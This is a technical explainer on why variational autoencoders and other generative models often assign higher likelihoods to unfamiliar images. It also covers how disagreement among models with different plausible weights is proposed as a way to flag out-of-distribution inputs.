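# Parameter Uncertainty in Variational Autoencoders as a Check on Overconfident Likelihoods

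## Variational autoencoders and the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples, most often images. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model. A trained VAE can generate new images that resemble its training images. It also assigns any image a likelihood, a number that measures how readily the model would produce that image.

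Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier trained on known bacteria may confidently assign a newly discovered species to one of the known classes. A low likelihood under a VAE could warn the user that an input is unlike the training data. This check often fails, because a VAE can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than its training images. One proposed fix is to keep many settings of the network weights that all fit the training data, and to treat disagreement among the resulting models as the warning sign. Understanding both the failure and the fix requires knowing what a VAE's likelihood is and how to compute it.

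### From a code to an image and back

Kingma and Welling assume that every data point x arises in two steps. A random process first draws a short vector of numbers z, the latent code, from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. It then draws x from a distribution p(x|z,θ), which a neural network with weights θ, the decoder, computes from the code. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white; for real-valued data, it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

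A code is much shorter than the image it represents. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, found no benefit in using more than 10 code dimensions for greyscale images of 784 pixels. For two sets of colour images with 3,072 values per image, they chose 20 and 70 dimensions.

Nobody observes the code behind a given image, so the likelihood has to take in every code that might have produced it:

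p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x|z,θ) p(z) dz

The integral has no closed form because it contains a nonlinear network. Averaging over codes drawn at random from the prior does not help much, since nearly all of them decode to some other image and contribute almost nothing.

For continuous data, p(x|θ) is a density, and integrating it over a region gives a probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) makes this point but still uses the term "log-likelihood", as most of the literature does.

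Kingma and Welling handled the integral by adding a second network, the encoder, with weights φ. It takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code. These define a distribution q(z|x,φ) over the codes that could plausibly have generated the image. q is an approximation because the exact distribution, p(z|x,θ), is as hard to compute as the likelihood. Using one encoder for all images avoids a separate iterative computation for each.

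### What training maximises

An identity links the log-likelihood to a quantity that one can estimate:

log p(x|θ) = ELBO(x) + KL[q(z|x,φ) ‖ p(z|x,θ)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two match and never negative. The first term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error. Written out, the bound has two parts:

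ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z,θ)] − KL[q(z|x,φ) ‖ p(z)], with z drawn from q(z|x,φ)

The first part is the reconstruction term, which is the log-probability of recovering the original image after encoding and decoding it. The second is a penalty for moving the code distribution away from the prior. When both distributions are Gaussian, each coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the penalty. A coordinate that stays at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing, but it also carries no information about the image. Moving it to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 0.82, which is worthwhile only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

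Training maximizes the sum of the ELBO over the training images by gradient ascent on θ and φ together. Kingma and Welling write the code as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness then no longer depends on the weights, so gradients can pass through the random draw. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough with batches of 100.

This procedure is approximate maximum likelihood. Exact maximum likelihood would choose the θ that maximizes the log-likelihood of the training data. With enough data, that θ also minimizes the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model. A VAE instead maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Part of any increase in the bound may come from a better encoder narrowing the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood, which leaves the likelihood itself unchanged.

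The VAE's training objective sums over training images only, so no term directly lowers the likelihood of other inputs. Training also produces a point estimate of the weights, whereas a Bayesian VAE would have a distribution over them.

### Estimating the likelihood of one image

The ELBO could stand in for the log-likelihood of a test image, but the gap differs from image to image. Detection studies usually prefer importance sampling. Draw K codes z₁, …, z_K from the encoder's distribution for x, and compute

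p(x|θ) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(x|zₖ,θ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x,φ)

Dividing by q corrects for drawing the codes from the encoder instead of the prior. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) uses the fact that this average is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, although its logarithm is too low on average. With K = 1 the expected logarithm is the ELBO, and a larger K can only tighten the bound. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, gives the same ordering.

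The true likelihood p(x|θ) depends only on the decoder and the prior, but the estimate also depends on the encoder. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the estimate as p̂(x|θ,φ) to show this dependence. The encoder can greatly affect the estimate's accuracy. Suppose there are only two codes, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5, and the decoder gives an image a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.001 under B. The true likelihood is 0.1005. An encoder that picks A 90% of the time will give an estimate close to this within a few dozen draws. An encoder that picks A 1% of the time is still right on average, because each rare draw of A enters the average as 10. But about 60% of the time, a run of 50 draws will not include A, and the estimate will be near 0.0005, about two hundred times too low.

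Training fits the encoder to familiar images, so it is most likely to make errors on unfamiliar ones. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that a single fitted encoder does not generalise to unfamiliar images and gives confidently wrong codes for them. Two VAEs with the same decoder but different encoders can therefore give very different likelihood estimates for the same unfamiliar image.

### One test input and no labels

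Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato define the detection problem as deciding whether a single new input came from the same distribution as the training set (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). The training set is large, with more than 25,000 inputs of more than 500 dimensions each, all drawn independently from one distribution. These inputs have no class labels, and there are no out-of-distribution examples to learn from. Researchers sometimes relax this last condition slightly. For example, Ren and colleagues tuned one setting of their method on a third image collection, separate from the out-of-distribution images in the final test.

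Papers also define "unfamiliar" differently. Ren and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution when its class is not among the training classes. A badly blurred photograph of a known class would not be out-of-distribution by their definition, but it could be by Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's.

Without labels, the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs has no unique answer. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe it as dividing the input space into a regular part, which holds most of the probability (say 95%), and an irregular remainder. Infinitely many divisions meet this requirement. For a standard Gaussian, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, but so does everything outside the interval from −0.063 to 0.063. Most people would call the first division sensible and the second absurd, but that preference is an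 assumption beyond the 95% requirement.

The density-threshold rule supplies it by counting the regions of highest density as regular. It goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, who was concerned with industrial uses of neural networks, where it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service. His test case was the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In the notation above, the rule flags x whenever

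p(x|θ) < τ

for some cut-off τ. One way to set τ is to compute the likelihoods of familiar images kept out of training and take the value that 95% of them exceed. The rule will then wrongly flag about one familiar input in twenty, and choosing τ has required no unfamiliar example. The reasoning behind the rule, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it, is that a classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to decide reliably there. Their own experiments then showed the rule failing on ordinary image collections.

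### The image pairs

Nearly all the experiments train a model on one public image collection and use another as the unfamiliar one. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers, both at 32 by 32 pixels. Because the images in each pair of collections are the same size, one model can score both.

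In "A vs B", A is the training set and B is the unfamiliar set. For example, "Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST" means that a model trained on images of clothing is tested on digits. The order affects the results. Nalisnick et al. and Ren et al. report CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report SVHN vs CIFAR-10, so their figures on this pair are not comparable. Glazunov and Zarras ran both pairs in both directions because a score can do well in one direction by luck.

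A harder test draws the familiar and unfamiliar inputs from the same dataset. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained on eight of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, treated the other two as unfamiliar, and averaged the results over five such splits. In one split, the missing classes are shirts and sneakers, while T-shirts, pullovers and ankle boots remain in the training set. The detector then has to separate items that look much alike, which is closer to what an applied system would face than distinguishing clothing from digits. To make the test more realistic still, Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from bacterial gene sequences, in which the unfamiliar test classes are those that biologists discovered after 2016.

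### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each test image a score, and a cut-off turns the scores into decisions. Glazunov and Zarras regard the choice of cut-off as an open question. Like most of the field, they avoid choosing one by using measures that evaluate a detector across all cut-offs, following *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

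Suppose a detector that uses a model trained on Fashion-MNIST ranks five test images, strangest first, as digit, shoe, digit, digit, coat.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar image ranks as stranger than a random familiar one. The three digits and two garments here form six digit–garment pairs. The first digit outranks both garments, and each of the other two outranks only the coat, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank unfamiliar images as less strange than familiar ones. Reversing the score would help, but only someone who already had examples of the unfamiliar kind would know to do so.

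The false-positive rate at 80% true positives (FPR80) measures the detector at one cut-off from the sweep. With unfamiliar images as the positive class, it is the share of familiar images flagged when the cut-off is just loose enough to flag at least 80% of the unfamiliar ones. Lower values are better. In the example, the detector has to flag all three digits to reach 80%, and at that cut-off it also flags the shoe, which is one of the two garments, so the FPR80 is 50%.

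The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures how pure the flagged set is. Precision is the fraction of flagged images that are unfamiliar, and recall is the fraction of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. Precision is 1 at the first digit in the list, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, which average to an AUPRC of about 0.81. This score is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 0.6 here. Chance-level AUPRC equals the share of positives in the test set, as *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) notes.

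Papers disagree on which class is positive, as *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), for instance, counts familiar images as positives. Under that convention, the same five-image ranking has an AUPRC of 0.75, against a chance level of 0.4, and an FPR80 of 67%. The AUROC is 0.67 under either convention, which makes it the safest figure to compare across papers.

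Ren and colleagues tested on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so chance-level AUPRC is 0.5 under both conventions. Few real systems would encounter such an even mixture. An FPR80 of 10%, with unfamiliar inputs as the positives, is a good result on these benchmarks. But if only one input in a thousand were unfamiliar, a detector with that FPR80 would raise about a hundred false alarms per thousand inputs, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

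## Why unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods than familiar ones

The density-threshold rule fails on the standard image pairs. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a VAE and two models whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, PixelCNN and Glow. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a Gaussian code of the same size. All three models gave higher likelihoods to MNIST images after training on Fashion-MNIST, and to SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10, than to the images they were trained on.

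The figures for Glow are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of 2 to the power 3,300 in favour of SVHN. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.96 bits on clothing and 1.83 on digits. The whole histogram of unfamiliar images is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so outliers do not explain the averages. Stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

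The inversion occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. Anyone who blames the inversion on bad density models in general would have to explain why the models fail in only one direction.

### Low variance, high density

Nalisnick and colleagues explain which set of images scores higher by the spread of pixel values. In a toy case, the familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which the model has learned exactly, and the unfamiliar values have mean 0 and variance 0.25. The model's log-density at x is a constant minus x²/2, so the unfamiliar values score higher by ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375 nats on average (a nat is the natural-log unit, about 1.44 bits). Over 3,072 independent values, the advantage grows to 1,152 nats. If the model instead learns the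 narrower distribution, values from the wider one score lower by 1.5 nats each on average, which reproduces the asymmetry.

For real images, they expand the log-likelihood to second order around a mean that both collections are assumed to share:

E_q[log p(x|θ)] − E_p\*[log p(x|θ)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀|θ) (Σ_q − Σ_p\*)}

Here p\* is the training distribution, q the unfamiliar one, x₀ the shared mean, and each Σ a covariance matrix of pixel values. Where the log-likelihood curves downwards, the collection with the smaller covariance gets the higher average. SVHN and CIFAR-10 do have similar pixel means. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a version of Glow that stretches space by the same factor at every input, the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

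(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian code and the α's depend on the network weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They could also raise the likelihood of either collection just by greying its images, which shrinks the variance.

The expansion is admittedly crude. The result that holds for all weights applies only to constant-volume flows, not to the standard Glow or to VAEs. It also leaves out correlations between pixels, which are strong in photographs.

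### Simple images and shared backgrounds

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. They scored many collections with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, followed by three greyscale collections with large black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. They measured complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression. Its correlation with likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Compressed size alone would have been about as good or bad at detecting unfamiliar images as the likelihood was. For CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.083 with both Glow and PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN. They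 did not test a VAE.

In a controlled experiment, they also averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side and enlarged the result to its original size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. Averaging makes the images simpler, but it also lowers their variance. For example, averaging a two-by-two block of independent values cuts the variance to a quarter, so the variance account predicts the same rise.

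Ren and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to the background. When a PixelCNN++ is trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the black pixels around the object contribute most of the likelihood, and digits have many black pixels. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.091, and it rose to 0.996 when they divided out the likelihood under a second model that had learned mainly the background. If this explanation is right, images whose background resembles that of the training set should get high likelihoods, whatever the object. Greyscale images make it hard to tell whether background or simplicity is responsible, because a black background is both familiar and simple. A model trained on CIFAR-10 is a better test, because its training photographs seldom have a plain black background. Serrà and colleagues found that the likelihood's AUROC for such a model against MNIST digits was 0.001 or 0.002,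 which fits simplicity better than background.

The design of the networks may explain why simple images get high likelihoods. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training collection. A model that has mainly learned that neighbouring pixels resemble each other will give a high likelihood to any smooth image.

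### Entropy, and the evidence of 2026

Variance and simplicity are both aspects of entropy, the average of −log density under a distribution's own density. A distribution concentrated on a few similar images has low entropy. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who had developed the entropy explanation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). For a familiar distribution P, an unfamiliar distribution Q and a model p_θ:

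E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

For likelihood to work as a detector, the left side should be positive. Even with a perfect model, where KL(P‖p_θ) = 0, the left side is negative if the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖p_θ).

The 2018 figures for Glow fit this pattern. A Glow trained on SVHN has an average negative log-likelihood of 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. A distribution's entropy cannot exceed its average negative log-likelihood under any model, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.06 bits per dimension. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.39 bits on the same images, which is at least 0.33 bits per dimension above their entropy, or about 1,000 bits per image. By that measure it is a bad model of house numbers. It still gives them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, which average 3.46 bits, because the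 entropy of house numbers is so low. These figures don't show how much of the 3.46 bits is entropy and how much is due to poor fit.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images. With Glows trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, a collection of faces, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 as the noise increased. A detector in actual use cannot add noise only to the unfamiliar images, because identifying them is its task. Their method therefore uses a separate pretrained network to measure how closely each image resembles the training set, and adds more noise when the resemblance is weaker. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The likelihood then depends only on the amount of noise, and all the information about what is familiar comes from the pretrained network.

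The inversion is much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the best mean AUROC, 0.858. They attribute the rarity of the inversion to fewer dimensions (most of the tables have under 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values) and to weaker correlations between columns.

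But their count depends on a lenient definition of failure. A failure counts only if most of the rival detectors beat the flow and the narrowest of those wins exceeds a set margin, so one narrow win is enough to rule it out even if all the other rivals win by a wide margin. On the "yeast" dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and 7 of the 13 rivals did better, but one did so by only 0.0002, so the result did not count as a failure. The flow's average performance is a better argument for their view. The problem is still open for images. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still treat the inversion as a limit on likelihood scores and object to reducing a whole model to one number.

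### The densest point is not a typical point

The threshold rule can also fail because, in high dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost no samples. A standard Gaussian in D dimensions is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie close to a sphere of radius √D around it. With D = 3,072, the radius is about 55. The log-density at the origin is 1,536 nats above the average for samples, whose log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. In practice, a sample near the origin will never occur, yet under the threshold rule, the origin would count as the most normal point.

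Plain images also seem to get high likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs only 0.59 bits per dimension to encode a uniform mid-grey image, far fewer than any average they report for real photographs.

Almost all samples fall in the typical set, where the log-density is close to its average, which is minus the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether inputs belong to this set, which treats likelihoods that are too high as suspicious, as well as those that are too low. If typicality is the right explanation, higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images do not necessarily mean the model is bad, as Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020).

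The test caught many of the 2018 failures, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between kinds of model. It estimates the average from a batch of inputs of one type, which Serrà and colleagues consider a limitation. When applied to single images, a test of this kind also misses unfamiliar ones whose likelihoods happen to be average.

### The price of a grey pixel

One cause is specific to how researchers often build autoencoders. The decoder outputs a value x̂ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the Bernoulli log-likelihood is

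Σᵢ [xᵢ log x̂ᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − x̂ᵢ)]

The Bernoulli likelihood is a proper probability only if every pixel is exactly black (0) or white (1), but it is commonly used for grey pixels too. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, looked at the highest log-likelihood a pixel can get, which occurs when the reconstruction is perfect (x̂ᵢ = xᵢ). For a black or white pixel it is 0. For a pixel of value 0.5 it is log 0.5, or −0.693 nats. An image of clothing with 300 mid-grey pixels can never score above about −208 nats, however good the decoder, so a digit in pure black and white can lose 200 nats to bad reconstruction and still score higher.

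In experiments on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the share of zero-valued pixels in an image correlated at 0.81 with its Bernoulli score. The continuous Bernoulli, which adds the normalising constant that grey values require, did no better, with a correlation of 0.87.

One proposed fix is to replace the Bernoulli with a Gaussian, whose best score is the same for every pixel value. Another is to keep the Bernoulli but flag images whose log-likelihood varies a lot between repeated estimates. The table gives the AUROC for both. Both methods' scores measure only how well the model reconstructs the image, averaged over pixels, and leave out the rest of the VAE's likelihood.

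| Model and output distribution | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST: mean | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST: variance | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: mean | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, Bernoulli | 0.393 | 0.982 | 0.604 | 0.051 |
| VAE, Gaussian | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| Five autoencoders, Bernoulli | 0.230 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.086 |
| Five autoencoders, Gaussian | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

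The variance in the VAE rows comes from drawing many latent codes from one trained model, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weights. The five autoencoders have no random latent code, so their variance comes from differences in their weights.

Both fixes work on the clothing and digit images, but neither works when the familiar images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar ones are SVHN house numbers. The Gaussian likelihood makes the problem much worse, and the variance is lower for the house numbers than for the photographs. Yong and colleagues suspect that their colour models had learned to copy any input, because the reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals.

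The Bernoulli output cannot fully explain the failure on clothing and digits either. The VAEs that Nalisnick and colleagues tested had a categorical output, with a separate probability for each pixel value, so they could give a grey pixel as high a probability as a black one. They still assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images, and so did Glow, which has no Bernoulli output.

### Is the model wrong, or the question?

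Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the inversion to misestimation, meaning that the models have learned the wrong density. They dispute the typicality account because it depends on the relevant unfamiliar images being able to lie where the true data distribution is dense. They assume instead that the two collections do not overlap, so no process that yields CIFAR-10 photographs would yield a house number. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero. In the entropy identity, KL(Q‖p_θ) would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it.

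The disagreement thus depends on whether the true distributions overlap, which nobody can observe from samples. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either collection makes its density positive everywhere. That is correct, but if the noise is small compared with the distance between the collections, the true CIFAR-10 density at an image of a house number will still be minute. Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore remains plausible for pairs as different as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though it is weaker for two kinds of clothing.

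Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a short proof of a version of this theorem. For any detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, someone can choose an unfamiliar distribution that puts at most 5% of its probability in the flagged region. The detector is no better than guessing against that distribution.

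Le Lan and Dinh go further and argue that density is the wrong quantity to threshold even when the model is perfect. Their starting point is that whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how a file encodes it. Densities do depend on it. If f is an invertible re-encoding, then

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Take a pixel whose brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, and store x² instead. No information is lost, but the density of the stored value is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. Dark pixels have become nine times as dense as bright ones.

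They prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a re-encoding that changes only one coordinate can make each point's density equal its score. The typicality test can also fail, because another re-encoding makes the density uniform, so every point is equally typical. Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help, since a re-encoding can leave a standard Gaussian unchanged and still swap the densities of one normal and one anomalous point.

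One illustration uses ordinary pixel coordinates. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread over a volume of 1,000 units in colour space. About one in a thousand is white, and these occupy a volume of one unit, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a rule that flags low-density pixels would accept them and flag a rare dark grey that looks almost the same as the black.

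The argument shows that likelihoods cannot guarantee anomaly detection, but it does not show that coordinates cause the failure on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose an encoding to fool a detector, but they point out that cameras, film and downsampling all shape pixel values for reasons unrelated to anomalies. They recommend scoring images by the ratio of two densities instead, because the re-encoding factor cancels. Someone then has to specify the second density, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

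### What uncertainty about the weights could reveal

Several of these causes would remain even if the true parameters were known and sampled models could no longer differ. The toy Gaussian model was exact and still assigned higher likelihoods to the low-variance values. High-dimensional densities would still peak where no samples fall, and changing the encoding would still change how inputs rank by density. The Bernoulli ceiling comes from the output formula, so it applies to every setting of the weights.

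Uncertainty about the weights could expose only one of these causes, misestimation, and only in part. If there are too few training data to determine the density far from the familiar images, different weights can fit those images equally well and still differ elsewhere. But if the error comes from the architecture or the training objective, all the models may make it together. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) names both as possible sources of misestimation, and cites work in which design changes to a flow improved detection even though its likelihood got worse. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows, SVHN's likelihoods remained higher than CIFAR-10's by almost the same margin, which suggests that the five models shared whatever causes the inversion on that pair.

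Which inputs count as typical also depends partly on estimation. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found on synthetic data that the typical set of a learned model often overlaps little with the true one, even when the model family includes the true distribution. It proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical under all of them.

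Disagreement between models might still flag an unfamiliar image whose high likelihood has some other cause. Five Glows could all give a house number a high likelihood while differing by hundreds of nats, and averaging them would hide those differences. A measure based only on the differences also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a re-encoding shifts every model's log-density at a given image by the same amount. Yong and colleagues' experiments with five Bernoulli autoencoders show that this can work. On clothing and digits, the ceiling on grey pixels made the models' mean score worse than chance, at 0.230, while the variance between them reached 0.999. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, however, the same variance gave 0.086.

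## One best-fitting model against many plausible ones

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that remains even when the right model is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link interest in separating the two to practical applications with safety requirements. Using many VAEs to spot unfamiliar images is an attempt to measure epistemic uncertainty.

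Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. To that person, everyone else's uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. This convention leaves out doubt about the architecture.

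### What is uncertain in a VAE

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, studied networks that have both a latent variable and a distribution over the weights. A VAE has the same three sources of uncertainty:

- Output noise: with the code and the weights fixed, the decoder still outputs a distribution, such as a 70% chance that a pixel is white.
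- The latent code: several codes could have produced a given image.
- The weights: the training data do not settle which decoder is right.

Depeweg and colleagues count uncertainty from output noise and the latent variable as aleatoric and uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, because more data typically narrow only the distribution over the weights. Each image has its own latent code, so a million other images would still leave that code uncertain. This is why the latent variable counts as aleatoric, even though *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) traces aleatoric uncertainty to "our lack of knowledge of the value of the latent variables", which sounds epistemic.

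An ordinary VAE models the output noise and the latent code, but it has a single value for each weight, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the weights.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For a pixel value y and weights θ drawn from the posterior p(θ|D),

Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y|θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|θ])

where the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Dense Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how to estimate them for a model with a latent variable. Fix the weights, draw many latent codes, and record the mean and variance of the predictions, then repeat with other weights. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric term, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic one.

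Suppose two decoders are equally plausible. If both give a pixel a 50% chance of being white, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives a 100% chance and the other 0%, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. A user who sees only a single VAE's output of 50% cannot tell which of these situations holds.

*Position* (2025), a critique of these definitions, points out that epistemic uncertainty in the second situation is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain, since only two are left. The detection methods for VAEs use the disagreement definition.

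They also apply it to a different quantity. The variance formula concerns a value not yet observed, whereas a detector compares the likelihoods that different models give an image it already has. The likelihood p(x|θ) already averages over output noise and latent codes, so each setting of the weights yields one number. If the likelihood estimates are accurate, that number can vary between models only because their weights differ.

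### The argument for using disagreement

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over parameters:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, which expresses how plausible each setting was before anyone saw the data. A Bayesian VAE keeps this whole distribution, in practice as a finite set of sampled models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's argument for doing so comes down to five premises:

1. Many parameter settings explain the training data.
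2. Ordinary training keeps only one of them.
3. The training data constrain the models near familiar inputs and not elsewhere.
4. Plausible models therefore agree on how likely familiar inputs are and disagree on others.
5. Disagreement about an input therefore marks it as unfamiliar.

They support the last step by asking what would happen if the test image x\* joined the training data. The posterior would become

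p(θ|D, x\*) = p(θ|D) · p(x\*|θ) / p(x\*|D)

where p(x\*|D) is the likelihood averaged over the posterior. If every model gives x\* the same likelihood, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. If two models are equally plausible and one gives x\* three times the likelihood that the other does, their probabilities move from 50–50 to 75–25. Disagreement therefore measures how much the image would reveal about the weights. Active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it will learn from, uses the same idea to pick the most informative ones.

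But an image can be uninformative and still be unfamiliar. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that perfect density models would all assign a low likelihood to an unfamiliar input. A detector that measured only disagreement between the models would then accept the input, although the low likelihoods would have shown that it was unfamiliar. The method needs models that are wrong about unfamiliar inputs in different ways.

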